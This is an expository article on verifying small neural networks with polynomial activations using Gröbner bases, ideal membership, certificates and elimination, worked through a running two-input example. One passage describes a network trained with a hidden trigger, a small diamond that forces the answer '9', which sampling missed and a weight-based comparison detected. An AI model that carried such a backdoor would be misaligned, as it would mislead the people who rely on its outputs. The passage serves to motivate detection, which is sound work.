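# Gröbner Bases for the Complete Verification of Small Neural Networks with Polynomial Activations

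## Polynomial networks, input-output properties and complete checks

Neural network verification seeks to prove that a trained network gives acceptable outputs on every input in some set, including untested ones. When a network computes polynomials, a question about its inputs and outputs becomes a question about polynomial equations and inequalities. Algebraists' main computational tool for these problems is the Gröbner basis, a rewritten form of a system of polynomial equations that shows whether the system has a solution. How far this tool can verify a network depends on the network's size, the kind of question, and whether the solutions have to be real numbers.

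### Networks that compute polynomials

A feedforward network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants (the biases), and applies one fixed function, the activation, to every entry of the result. The last layer usually has no activation. The most common activation is ReLU, max(0, t), which is not a polynomial.

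A polynomial network is a feedforward network whose outputs are polynomials in its inputs. Activations such as t² or t³ produce such networks because sums, products and compositions of polynomials are polynomials. The degree grows quickly with depth. In *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026) note that s hidden layers with activation t^d give total degree d^s. For a fixed architecture the degree is bounded, so the possible outputs all lie in a finite-dimensional space of polynomials. Grosdos, Robeva and Zubkov (2025), in *Algebraic Geometry of Rational Neural Networks*, point out that every continuous non-polynomial activation gives an infinite-dimensional space instead, where the usual tools of algebraic geometry are hard to apply.

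One very small network will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units with the activation t², and one output:

z₁ = (x₁ + x₂)²
z₂ = (x₁ − x₂)²
y = z₁ − z₂

On the input (3, 1), the hidden units are 16 and 4, and the output is 12. For any input, expanding the squares gives y = 4x₁x₂, because the x₁² and x₂² terms cancel.

### Why anyone uses polynomial activations

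Few neural networks use polynomial activations. The older reason for using them is encrypted computation. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot read. For example, a hospital can encrypt a scan and have a server run the network on it, and only the hospital can decrypt the answer. In *CryptoNets*, Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues (2016) converted trained networks into ones that run on encrypted data. They reached 99% accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, at about 59,000 predictions an hour on a single PC.

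CKKS, now the standard encryption scheme for this kind of work, supports only addition, multiplication and the rotation of arrays, as Kern, Manino and colleagues explain in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026). Encrypted networks must therefore replace ReLU and similar activations with polynomials. The square was the first activation adopted for these networks, according to *Activate Me!* (2025), and its low degree is a large part of its appeal. Each multiplication of encrypted numbers uses up one of a limited number of levels, and *AutoPoly-HE* (2026), which presents a framework for learning activation polynomials from data, identifies the degree as the main source of computational overhead in its setting. Low degree also suits algebraic methods, but designers don't always choose it, because approximating ReLU closely requires a polynomial of high degree.

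A more recent reason comes from interpretability research, where people try to work out what a network does from its weights. A bilinear layer multiplies two linear maps of the input entry by entry, (Wx) ⊙ (Vx), with no activation function. Each entry is a product of two linear expressions, so it has degree 2. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) found in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* that language models with such layers reached the same loss as models with a standard gated layer given equal training time, and a marginally worse loss given equal data. They also show that any output of a bilinear layer without biases is a weighted sum of squares of linear expressions. In the running example, a single bilinear unit computing (2x₁)(2x₂) gives the same function as the two squares with weights 1 and −1.

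Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, extend the idea by also making a transformer's attention mechanism polynomial, with degree 5. Polynomials appeal to this line of work because composing them always gives another polynomial, as *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) states explicitly.

### Properties and counterexamples

A property is the claim that every input in one set gives an output in another. In the notation of *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), x ∈ D_in implies f(x) ∈ D_out. For the running example, D_in might be the square where x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1, and D_out the numbers up to 4. That property is true because 4x₁x₂ cannot exceed 4 on the square.

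Researchers study local robustness more than any other property. Its input set is a small ball or box around one correctly classified input, and its output set contains the score vectors in which the correct class scores highest. Other claims can be rewritten in this form. For example, *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) considers network equivalence, meaning that two networks compute the same function. This can be stated as a property by running both networks on the same input, subtracting their outputs, and requiring the difference to be zero.

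Verifiers look for a counterexample, an input in the input set whose output falls outside the output set. If there is none, the property holds. The field's yearly competition works this way. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a specification file describes a counterexample, so a tool proves the property by showing that nothing satisfies the file. For the square above, the file would contain −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 and y > 4, together with the network.

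### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if it is sound and, given enough time, settles every instance by a proof or a counterexample. Definitions vary slightly. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) lists termination as a separate requirement, while *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also counts a spurious counterexample as a failure of soundness. The competition awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, which gives some idea of how seriously the field takes wrong answers.

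Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Interval arithmetic is a more useful method that is sound but not complete. It computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, using only the bounds from the previous layer. Take the running example on the square where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the property y ≥ 0, which holds there because y = 4x₁x₂. Interval arithmetic bounds z₁ between 0 and 4 and z₂ between 0 and 1, so it bounds y between −1 and 4. It does not account for z₁ and z₂ depending on the same inputs, so it cannot rule out z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1, which never occur together.

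Cutting the square into smaller squares and repeating the calculation on each often fixes this, but here it never finishes. On the square at the origin with side ε, the calculation gives −ε² as the lower bound for y, which is below zero however small ε is. An algebraic method that uses the cancellation gets the answer in one line.

### Why testing is not enough

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes that a test checks one input vector. An input set usually has infinitely many, so tests can easily miss violations, even in two dimensions. For example, the running example violates the property that its output never exceeds 3.9 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1, because the input (1, 1) gives 4. But the violating inputs fill only two slivers, at the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which together cover about 0.016% of the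 square. A thousand random tests would miss both slivers about 85% of the time.

Kern and colleagues measured a much worse case on networks for encrypted inference. When a designer replaces an activation with a polynomial, the polynomial is accurate only on a chosen interval and grows without bound outside it, so a single neuron whose input leaves the interval can ruin the output. Designers usually choose the intervals by running the network on a dataset and recording the values that occur. Kern and colleagues did this for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and found that no image in a separate test set pushed a neuron outside its recorded range. But when they searched for violations, allowing rotations of up to 17 degrees and a little noise, they found them for 46.7% of the images.

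Sampling can also miss deliberately hidden behaviour. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a polynomial network on photographs of house numbers, then taught it to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in the corner. Comparing the network's outputs on clean photographs before and after this change did not reveal the hidden behaviour, but a comparison computed from the weights did.

There is therefore reason to want proofs, but most existing verifiers do not suit these networks. The strongest ones were developed for ReLU and similar activations, and Kern and colleagues remark that many of the techniques these verifiers use do not readily apply to polynomial networks of high degree.

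### Two ways to write the same network

An algebraic method needs the network as a system of polynomial equations, and there are two obvious ways to produce one. The first gives each neuron its own variable and its own equation. For the running example, that means setting three polynomials to zero:

g₁ = z₁ − (x₁ + x₂)²
g₂ = z₂ − (x₁ − x₂)²
g₃ = y − z₁ + z₂

The alternative is to substitute each layer into the next until only inputs and outputs remain, which leaves the single equation y − 4x₁x₂ = 0. Both encodings describe the same function, because the inputs fix the value of every hidden unit.

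On a network this small, substitution is better in every respect, because it removes two variables and two equations while the degree stays at 2. In deeper networks, however, substitution raises the degree. Consider a network with ten inputs, five hidden layers of ten squaring units each, and one output. Written neuron by neuron, it has many variables, but no equation has degree above 2. Substitution leaves only eleven variables, but the degree rises to 2⁵ = 32, and a polynomial of degree 32 in ten variables can have about 1.47 billion terms.

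| Network | Encoding | Variables | Equations | Degree | Terms in the longest equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | one equation per neuron | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Running example | substituted | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ten inputs, five hidden layers of ten | one equation per neuron | 61 | 51 | 2 | up to 67 |
| Ten inputs, five hidden layers of ten | substituted | 11 | 1 | 32 | up to 1.47 billion |

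The coefficients of all these polynomials come from the weights and biases, which we assume from here on are rational numbers. Wurm makes the same assumption, so that a network has a finite description that a computer can process exactly, while the inputs still range over the real numbers. This is a mild restriction, since every finite floating-point number is rational. However, Ladner and colleagues warn that, because of rounding, the output of a network as it actually runs may differ from its output in real arithmetic. An exact proof applies to the output in real arithmetic.

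### The ideal and the variety of the example

The three polynomials g₁, g₂ and g₃ are one description of the network among many. Multiply each of them by any polynomial you like and add up the results, and the sum is still zero wherever g₁, g₂ and g₃ are all zero. The set of all such combinations, a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + a₃g₃ with arbitrary polynomials a₁, a₂ and a₃, is the ideal that the three polynomials generate. One of its members is

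g₁ − g₂ + g₃ = y − 4x₁x₂.

The substituted equation was therefore in the ideal all along, and the cancellation that interval arithmetic missed is a piece of algebra inside it.

The variety is the set of points at which all the given polynomials are zero. Here it contains one point (x₁, x₂, z₁, z₂, y) for each input, recording the values in a correct run of the network, so it is a two-dimensional surface in five-dimensional space. Every polynomial in the ideal is zero at every point of the variety. A Gröbner basis generates the same ideal as the original polynomials, so it has the same variety. *Algebraic Approach to Ridge-Regularized Mean Squared Error Minimization* (2025) notes this and uses the same terms to describe the training of a very small ReLU network.

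We can check properties of the network by adding polynomials to the list. For example, we add y − 1 to find the inputs that give the output 1. This enlarges the ideal and reduces the variety from a surface to a curve, and the inputs along that curve are those with x₁x₂ = 1/4. If the added polynomials describe a counterexample to a property and the resulting variety is empty, the property holds.

### Equations, inequalities and distances

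Some properties can be written as equations that must hold everywhere, such as the claim that swapping the two inputs never changes the output, or that two networks are equivalent. A bound such as y ≤ 4 on a square requires inequalities to describe both the output condition and the allowed inputs. Robustness can also be expressed as a distance. Suppose the sign of y decides between two classes. The input (3, 1) then belongs to the positive class, and the nearest point where y is zero is (3, 0), one unit away, so no smaller change can alter the decision. Alexandr and colleagues treat robustness this way, as the distance from an input to the points where two class scores are equal.

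Gröbner bases decide whether equations have a common solution in the complex numbers, while a network's inputs are real. When its two inputs are equal, the running example outputs 4x₁², which is never negative for real inputs, so it never outputs −4. But the equations x₁ = x₂ and 4x₁x₂ = −4 have the complex solutions x₁ = x₂ = i and x₁ = x₂ = −i, so a check over the complex numbers would fail to prove this true claim. Any proof the check does produce is sound, because a system with no complex solution has no real one either.

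This makes no difference for an equation that must hold on all inputs, because a polynomial that is zero at every real point is the zero polynomial, and so is also zero at every complex point. It matters most for inequalities, because the complex numbers have no order and "y ≤ 4" is meaningless for them. Distances are an intermediate case. The nearest point satisfies a system of polynomial equations, and Alexandr and colleagues compute all the complex solutions, discard the non-real ones, and take the closest of the rest.

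## An equation that must hold for every input

The simplest properties to verify are equations, such as the claim that y = 4x₁x₂ on every input of the running example. Moving everything to one side gives a polynomial p that should be zero in every correct run of the network. We can prove the claim by showing that p belongs to the ideal of the neuron equations. Deciding whether a given polynomial lies in a given ideal is the ideal membership problem. Buchberger (2001), in *Gröbner Bases*, recalls that it was called the "main problem of polynomial ideal theory" in older literature.

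For polynomials in one variable, long division is enough to test whether p is in the ideal. Any set of such polynomials generates the same ideal as their greatest common divisor, so p is in the ideal exactly when dividing p by that divisor leaves no remainder. Long division in several variables also requires choosing which term of a polynomial counts as the leading one and which divisor to try first.

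### Choosing a leading term

A monomial is a product of powers of variables, such as x₁²x₂. A monomial order ranks all monomials, and the leading term of a polynomial is the term with the highest-ranked monomial. The textbook chapter *Symbolic algorithms* requires that 1 rank below every other monomial and that multiplying two monomials by a third never change which of them ranks higher. These conditions imply that no sequence of monomials can descend forever, so division always stops.

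Lexicographic order works like a dictionary. If x₁ ranks above x₂, we compare the powers of x₁ first and look at x₂ only to break a tie, so x₁ ranks above x₂¹⁰⁰. Degree orders compare total degree first, so x₂¹⁰⁰ ranks above x₁. The choice of order doesn't change the ideal, but it can greatly change the amount of work. *Symbolic algorithms* gives an example with three equations in three unknowns. In a degree order, its Gröbner basis has 11 polynomials of degree at most 7, with no coefficient above 4. In lexicographic order, the basis has only 4 polynomials, but the degree reaches 34 and some coefficients have 22 digits.

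### Dividing by several polynomials

To divide f by g₁, …, gₘ, find the largest term of f that is divisible by the leading term of some divisor, and subtract the multiple of that divisor that cancels it. Then do the same with what is left. When no remaining term is divisible by a leading term, the process stops with a remainder r:

f = q₁g₁ + … + qₘgₘ + r

If r is zero, this equation proves that f is in the ideal. A nonzero r doesn't prove that f is outside it, because the remainder can depend on which divisor we try first. *Symbolic algorithms* divides x²y by x² and xy + y², in a degree order with x above y. If we try x² first, the remainder is 0, since x²y is y times x². If we try xy + y² first, we subtract x(xy + y²) to get −xy², then add y(xy + y²) to get y³. Neither x² nor xy divides y³, so the division stops with remainder y³, even though x²y is in the ideal.

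Both calculations are correct, so the difference between the two remainders, y³, must also be in the ideal. The problem with the divisors is that they cannot cancel the leading term of y³.

A Gröbner basis is a generating set without this defect. Every nonzero polynomial in the ideal has a leading term divisible by the leading term of some basis element. If we divide a polynomial f in the ideal by a Gröbner basis, the remainder is f minus other members of the ideal, so it is in the ideal too. The remainder must be zero, because otherwise some basis element could cancel its leading term and the division would not have stopped.

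The same reasoning shows that any two divisions of a polynomial f leave the same remainder, since the difference between two remainders is in the ideal and has no term left to cancel. This unique remainder is the normal form of f, and f is in the ideal exactly when its normal form is 0. Buchberger equivalently defines a Gröbner basis by this uniqueness. The quotients q₁, …, qₘ are not unique, however. *On the Complexity of CSP-based Ideal Membership Problems* (2020) points out that they can change with the order in which we list the basis, so a true claim can have several proofs.

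### Buchberger's algorithm

Bruno Buchberger introduced Gröbner bases and an algorithm for computing them in his 1965 doctoral thesis at Innsbruck. In 1976 he named them after his supervisor, Wolfgang Gröbner.

The algorithm looks for missing leading terms. Division can go two ways only when the leading terms of two divisors both divide the same monomial, and the smallest such monomial is their least common multiple. The S-polynomial of two polynomials compares the two ways at exactly that point. We multiply each polynomial so that its leading term becomes the least common multiple, then subtract. For x² and xy + y² the least common multiple is x²y, which gives

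S = y·x² − x·(xy + y²) = −xy².

The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Start with the given polynomials as the list.
2. Take a pair from the list, compute its S-polynomial, and divide it by the list.
3. If the remainder is not zero, add it to the list.
4. Stop when every pair, including pairs with the new polynomials, gives remainder zero.

In the example, −xy² has remainder y³, so y³ joins the list. The pair xy + y² and y³ gives the S-polynomial y⁴, which y³ divides, and the pair x² and y³ gives zero. The list x², xy + y², y³ is therefore a Gröbner basis, and x²y now has remainder 0 whichever divisor we try first.

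The algorithm always stops, even though each new polynomial creates new pairs. The leading term of each new polynomial is not divisible by any earlier leading term, and Dickson's lemma rules out an infinite sequence of monomials with that property. Checking pairs is enough, even though the ideal contains infinitely many polynomials, because Buchberger proved that a list is a Gröbner basis if and only if all its S-polynomials have remainder zero. For linear polynomials, the algorithm reduces to Gaussian elimination, and for polynomials in one variable, to Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor.

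Most of the running time goes into dividing S-polynomials, many of which have remainder zero and so add nothing to the basis. Jean-Charles Faugère's F4 algorithm (1999) puts many S-polynomials into one large matrix and reduces them together by linear algebra. His F5 algorithm (2002) labels each polynomial with a record of how it arose and uses the labels to skip many of the useless divisions. Monagan notes in *Groebner bases* that all general-purpose computer algebra systems can compute these bases, though the worst-case complexity is very high.

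### The neuron equations are already a Gröbner basis

For the running example, take lexicographic order with the output first, then the hidden units, then the inputs: y, z₁, z₂, x₁, x₂. The three neuron equations were

g₁ = z₁ − (x₁ + x₂)²
g₂ = z₂ − (x₁ − x₂)²
g₃ = y − z₁ + z₂

and their leading terms are now z₁, z₂ and y. To test the claim y = 4x₁x₂, we divide y − 4x₁x₂ by them:

| Step | What is left |
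|---|---|
| start | y − 4x₁x₂ |
| subtract g₃ | z₁ − z₂ − 4x₁x₂ |
| subtract g₁ | −z₂ + x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + x₂² |
| add g₂ | 0 |

The remainder is 0, so the claim is true. For a false claim we would also need to know that the three equations form a Gröbner basis, and this takes no computation. If the leading terms of two polynomials have no variable in common, their S-polynomial always has remainder zero. For g₁ and g₂, for example, it is

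z₂g₁ − z₁g₂ = z₁(x₁ − x₂)² − z₂(x₁ + x₂)².

Division replaces z₁ by (x₁ + x₂)² and z₂ by (x₁ − x₂)², after which the two products are equal and cancel.

The same holds for polynomial networks of any depth. Each neuron has one equation, which sets its variable equal to a polynomial in variables from the previous layer. If later layers rank above earlier ones, the leading term of that equation is the neuron's own variable. No two equations share a leading variable, so the equations already form a Gröbner basis.

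Engineers who verify digital circuits use the same fact. In *Extracting Linear Relations from Gröbner Bases for Formal Verification of And-Inverter Graphs* (Kaufmann and Berthomieu, 2024), each logic gate gives a polynomial, such as g − ab for an AND gate with inputs a and b. If every gate's output is ranked above its inputs, division "comes down to substitution", and we replace each variable with the expression it equals until only the circuit's inputs remain. The difficulty is that the expressions grow during substitution, as they do in a deep polynomial network. Kaufmann and Berthomieu cite a study in which the intermediate results for 16-bit multipliers could have more than a million monomials.

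They therefore tried a degree order, which keeps the degree down during division. The neuron equations are then no longer a Gröbner basis. In the running example g₁ and g₂ both have leading term −x₁², and Buchberger's algorithm produces a basis of four polynomials:

y − z₁ + z₂
x₁x₂ − (z₁ − z₂)/4
x₁² + x₂² − (z₁ + z₂)/2
x₂³ − x₂(z₁ + z₂)/2 + x₁(z₁ − z₂)/4

Kaufmann and Berthomieu prove that, with such a basis, a linear claim follows from the linear basis elements alone. Replacing each product with a new variable makes a nonlinear claim linear. If t stands for x₁x₂, the claim becomes y − 4t = 0, and y − 4t is the sum of two linear polynomials in the enlarged ideal, y − z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ − 4t. Division is then easy. Computing the basis is still hard, and they call it practically infeasible for a whole circuit, so their program computes bases for small parts instead.

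### Why the test is complete for real inputs

After substitution removes the outputs and hidden units, the normal form is a polynomial h in the inputs alone. If the inputs are unrestricted, the claim is true exactly when h is zero at every real input. Only the zero polynomial has this property, because a nonzero polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d roots, and the same argument extends to more variables one at a time. The test is therefore sound and complete, since h = 0 proves the claim and any nonzero h means the claim is false for some real input.

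A counterexample is also easy to find. If no variable in h has a power above d, then h is nonzero at some point whose coordinates are whole numbers from 0 to d. For the false claim that the running example computes (x₁ + x₂)², the normal form of y − (x₁ + x₂)² is −(x₁ − x₂)². This is nonzero at (1, 0), one of the first points on the grid, where the network outputs 0 but (x₁ + x₂)² is 1.

If an equation between polynomials holds for all inputs in a box, however small, it holds for all inputs, because a polynomial that is zero throughout a box is zero everywhere. Restricting the inputs to values between −1 and 1 therefore does not change which equations hold.

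Random testing does badly at finding small violating regions, but it works very well for equations because a false equation fails almost everywhere. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, a nonzero polynomial of total degree D is zero with probability at most D/N when we draw each input at random from N whole numbers. Expanding the earlier network with ten inputs and five hidden layers would be a lot of work, but its degree is only 32. A single exact evaluation, with inputs drawn from 3.2 billion whole numbers, would miss a false claim of that degree with probability at most one in 100 million. Anyone who can accept that risk instead of a proof has little reason to compute the normal form.

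### Checking that two networks are equivalent

Network equivalence is an equation of this kind. Suppose someone proposes another network for the same task, with three squaring units and output v:

w₁ = (x₁ + x₂)²
w₂ = x₁²
w₃ = x₂²
v = 2w₁ − 2w₂ − 2w₃

To compare it with the running example, we put both sets of neuron equations in one list, with the same x₁ and x₂, and divide y − v. Each of the seven equations still has its own leading variable, so the list is a Gröbner basis. Substituting the hidden units gives

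(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² − 2(x₁ + x₂)² + 2x₁² + 2x₂² = 0,

and the networks are equivalent, although they have different numbers of hidden units and no obvious correspondence between their weights.

ReLU networks are harder to compare because their functions are made of many linear pieces. Wurm shows that deciding whether two ReLU networks compute the same function is in co-NP, the class of problems for which every "no" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. A proof that the networks differ only has to state which output differs and which linear piece each neuron is on, which leaves a system of linear inequalities to solve. Unless NP equals co-NP, there is in general no similarly short proof that two ReLU networks are the same. Wurm also shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if every activation is the identity, which makes the networks linear.

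Exact equivalence is also a strict requirement. If rounding changes the last weight of the second network from −2 to −1.99, the normal form of y − v becomes −0.01x₂². The networks are then no longer equivalent, even though their outputs differ by at most 0.01 when both inputs are between −1 and 1. Anyone who compresses a network will usually want a bound on the difference, which is an inequality.

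### Adding constraints on the inputs

Suppose now that the inputs must satisfy equations of their own, say x₁ = x₂ and x₁² + x₂² = 1, and that the property is that the output is never 3. A counterexample would be a solution of all the neuron equations together with

c₁ = x₁ − x₂
c₂ = x₁² + x₂² − 1
c₃ = y − 3

set to zero. Substituting y = 4x₁x₂ and x₁ = x₂ leaves two equations in x₂, namely 4x₂² − 3 = 0 and 2x₂² − 1 = 0. They contradict each other:

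(4x₂² − 3) − 2(2x₂² − 1) = −1.

If some x₂ satisfied both equations, the left side would be 0, and the right side is −1. So the output 3 is impossible. The argument works equally well without the substitutions, using the original six polynomials:

−g₁ + g₂ − g₃ + 2(x₁ − x₂)c₁ − 2c₂ + c₃ = −1.

The multipliers −1, 1, −1, 2(x₁ − x₂), −2 and 1 are the cofactors, and together they form a certificate. Anyone can check it by multiplying out the left side and confirming that everything cancels except −1. They don't need to know how the program found the cofactors, or to trust the program.

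Hilbert's Nullstellensatz guarantees that such a certificate always exists when there is no complex solution. It states that polynomials f₁, …, fₘ have no common complex zero exactly when there are polynomials q₁, …, qₘ with

q₁f₁ + … + qₘfₘ = 1,

or in other words when 1 is in their ideal. One direction is the argument just given, that 0 cannot equal 1. The other is Hilbert's theorem. It also gives a procedure: compute a Gröbner basis and look for a nonzero constant in it. If there is one, the system has no complex solution, and if there isn't, it has at least one. The computation only adds, multiplies and divides coefficients, so for a network with rational weights everything stays rational, including the certificate.

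Constraints also affect the test for equations. Suppose we claim that whenever the second hidden unit of the running example is 0, the two inputs are equal. This is true, because z₂ = (x₁ − x₂)². But with the constraint z₂ = 0 added, the ideal contains (x₁ − x₂)² but not x₁ − x₂, so the normal form of x₁ − x₂ is not zero and division alone fails to prove the claim. *Symbolic algorithms* uses a stronger form of the Nullstellensatz that explains this failure. If a polynomial is zero at every complex solution of a system, some power of it is in the ideal, though the polynomial itself may not be.

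A device known as the Rabinowitsch trick avoids having to guess the power. Write p for x₁ − x₂. A counterexample needs p to be nonzero, which is the same as saying that some number t satisfies tp = 1. So we add the polynomial 1 − tp to the list and look for 1 in the ideal. Here it is easy to find:

(1 + tp)(1 − tp) + t²p² = 1.

Both terms on the left are in the ideal because p² = (x₁ − x₂)² is in it. The trick turns any claim that some equations imply another into a search for a certificate, and the search succeeds exactly when the claim is true over the complex numbers.

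### Certificates in practice

Circuit verifiers already produce certificates of this kind for very large systems. Kaufmann and Hofstadler (2025), in *Recycling Algebraic Proof Certificates*, distinguish two formats. A Nullstellensatz proof is a single combination of the given polynomials, as in the example above. If it doesn't multiply out correctly, there is no clear way to locate the mistake. The other format records intermediate polynomials, so the checker can verify each step as it reads the file. Their own format combines the two by allowing each step to be a linear combination of earlier polynomials.

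One of their examples derives 1 from the five polynomials x + 2y − 2, −y − z + 1, a + 2b − 2, −b − z + 1 and a − x + 1. Adding twice −y − z + 1 to x + 2y − 2 gives x − 2z. The same combination with a and b in place of x and y gives a − 2z. Then

(a − x + 1) − (a − 2z) + (x − 2z) = 1.

The first two calculations are the same apart from the names of the variables, so Kaufmann and Hofstadler let the proof file store the pattern once and reuse it. For a multiplier circuit with a 1.8-gigabyte proof, this reduced the number of steps from 292,000 to 108,000, but the checking time only fell from 56.6 to 55.8 seconds and the file shrank by less than 1%. Polynomial networks would probably benefit even less, because circuits contain many identical parts, while each neuron in a trained network has its own weights.

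A certificate proves that a polynomial is in an ideal. Proving that a polynomial is not in the ideal is harder, because the proof relies on the divisors being a Gröbner basis. *f4ncgb* (2025), which presents software for polynomials whose variables do not commute, calls efficient certificates for this an open problem. The known general method amounts to running the algorithm again. The neuron equations of an unconstrained network avoid the problem because their leading variables are all different, which is easy to check. In other cases, a counterexample is usually the easiest evidence that a claim is false.

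### A system with complex solutions

Drop the constraint x₁ = x₂ and ask again whether the output can be 3 when x₁² + x₂² = 1. After substituting y = 4x₁x₂, the system is

f₁ = x₁² + x₂² − 1
f₂ = 4x₁x₂ − 3.

We use lexicographic order with x₁ above x₂, so the leading terms are x₁² and 4x₁x₂. Their least common multiple, ignoring coefficients, is x₁²x₂, and the S-polynomial is

x₂f₁ − (x₁/4)f₂ = (3/4)x₁ + x₂³ − x₂.

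Its leading term is (3/4)x₁. Neither x₁² nor x₁x₂ divides this, and the other terms have no x₁ in them, so the remainder is the whole polynomial. We multiply by 4/3 to make the leading coefficient 1 and add the result to the list:

f₃ = x₁ + (4/3)x₂³ − (4/3)x₂.

Next comes the pair f₂ and f₃. Multiplying f₃ by 4x₂ gives it the same leading term as f₂, and subtracting leaves

f₂ − 4x₂f₃ = −(16/3)x₂⁴ + (16/3)x₂² − 3.

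No leading term divides any of this either. After multiplying by −3/16 we have

f₄ = x₂⁴ − x₂² + 9/16.

From here on, every pair gives remainder zero. For f₁ and f₃, for example, the S-polynomial is

f₁ − x₁f₃ = −(4/3)x₁x₂³ + (4/3)x₁x₂ + x₂² − 1,

and replacing x₁x₂ by 3/4, as f₂ allows, turns it into −x₂² + 1 + x₂² − 1 = 0. The algorithm stops. Since x₁ divides the leading terms of f₁ and f₂, those two are now redundant, and the finished basis consists of f₃ and f₄. Written as equations, they are

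x₁ = (4/3)(x₂ − x₂³)
x₂⁴ − x₂² + 9/16 = 0.

As with a certificate, we can keep track of the cofactors during the run. They give

f₄ = x₂²f₁ − (x₁x₂/4 + 3/16)f₂,

which anyone can check by multiplying out.

The basis contains no constant, so the system has complex solutions. It has four, because the equation for x₂ has four different complex roots and each root determines a single value of x₁. Gröbner bases alone therefore cannot prove that the output 3 is impossible here. Determining whether any of the four solutions is real requires a separate check.

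### Elimination

The equation for x₂ in this basis no longer contains x₁. Computing the equations that a system implies for some of its variables is called elimination, and lexicographic order does it automatically. As *Symbolic algorithms* states, the basis elements that contain only the lowest-ranked variables generate every equation in the ideal that involves those variables alone. When there are finitely many solutions, we can find them by solving for the lowest variable and working upwards. Decker and Pfister, in *A First Course in Computational Algebraic Geometry*, do this for three numbers whose sum, sum of squares and sum of cubes are all 1. Their basis is

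z³ − z²
y² + yz − y + z² − z
x + y + z − 1.

The first polynomial shows that z is 0 or 1. Substituting each value into the other two gives the three solutions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

Elimination can find a network's possible outputs without testing a guessed value. In the earlier example, where x₁ = x₂ and x₁² + x₂² = 1, ranking y below all the other variables gives a basis that contains y − 2. This one calculation shows that 2 is the only possible output.

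When a network has more than one output, elimination finds equations relating the outputs. *Symbolic algorithms* includes the curve u = 1 − s², v = s³ − s, which we can treat as a network with one input, s, and two outputs, u and v. Eliminating s gives v² − u² + u³ = 0, which the outputs satisfy for every input.

We can also ask what a hidden layer makes available to later layers. If the inputs rank above the hidden units, division rewrites a polynomial in the inputs as a polynomial in the hidden units whenever possible. In the running example the normal form of x₁x₂ becomes (z₁ − z₂)/4, so later layers can compute the product from the hidden units. The normal form of x₁ is still x₁, which means that no polynomial in z₁ and z₂ gives back the input itself. Buchberger has a larger example, with the three polynomials

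i₁ = x₁² + x₂²
i₂ = x₁²x₂²
i₃ = x₁³x₂ − x₁x₂³.

Dividing x₁⁷x₂ − x₁x₂⁷ gives i₁²i₃ − i₂i₃, a formula that would be hard to guess.

Lexicographic bases usually require the most computation. Kaufmann and Berthomieu describe computing a basis in a degree order instead, then converting it to a lexicographic one. The best-known conversion method, FGLM, works when the system has finitely many solutions.

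Elimination has one more limitation, even over the complex numbers. It finds the equations that the outputs satisfy, but some values can satisfy all of those equations and still never occur. Take a network with outputs u = x₁ and v = x₁x₂, which squaring units can compute. The outputs satisfy no equation at all, since u and v can take almost any pair of values. But u = 0 and v = 1 never occur together, because v is 0 whenever x₁ is. To rule out that particular pair, we add it to the system as two more equations, x₁ = 0 and x₁x₂ − 1 = 0, and look for 1 in the ideal:

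x₂·x₁ − (x₁x₂ − 1) = 1.

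## A network with finitely many possible inputs

Gröbner bases left open whether the running example can output 3 when x₁² + x₂² = 1, because they don't separate real solutions from other complex ones. The problem goes away if each input can only be 0 or 1, like a pixel in a black-and-white image or a yes/no answer on a form. We express this restriction with one extra equation per input, known as a field equation:

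x₁² − x₁ = 0
x₂² − x₂ = 0

The only solutions of these equations, real or complex, are 0 and 1. The inputs determine every other variable in the network, so all solutions of the whole system are real. A check over the complex numbers therefore covers exactly the allowed inputs.

The running example computes y = 4x₁x₂. Since x₁² = x₁ and x₂² = x₂, we get y² = 16x₁²x₂² = 16x₁x₂ = 4y, so y² − 4y is in the ideal. This rules out the output 3, because adding y − 3 to the system puts a nonzero constant in the ideal:

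(y² − 4y) − (y − 1)(y − 3) = −3.

### Reading off the possible outputs

Elimination with y ranked lowest gives this Gröbner basis:

x₁² − x₁
x₁x₂ − y/4
x₁y − y
x₂² − x₂
x₂y − y
y² − 4y

The last polynomial factors as y(y − 4), so the possible outputs are exactly 0 and 4. Elimination can leave in values that never occur when the input set is infinite, but not when there are finitely many solutions. We can now check any bound on y against these two values. For example, y ≤ 4 is true and y ≤ 3.9 is false. The basis also contains x₁y − y = (x₁ − 1)y, so the output can be nonzero only when x₁ is 1.

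This works for any network with rational weights and 0/1 inputs. All its outputs are rational, so the elimination polynomial is a product of factors y − c, one for each possible output c. To decide an inequality on the output, we factor the polynomial and compare its roots with the bound.

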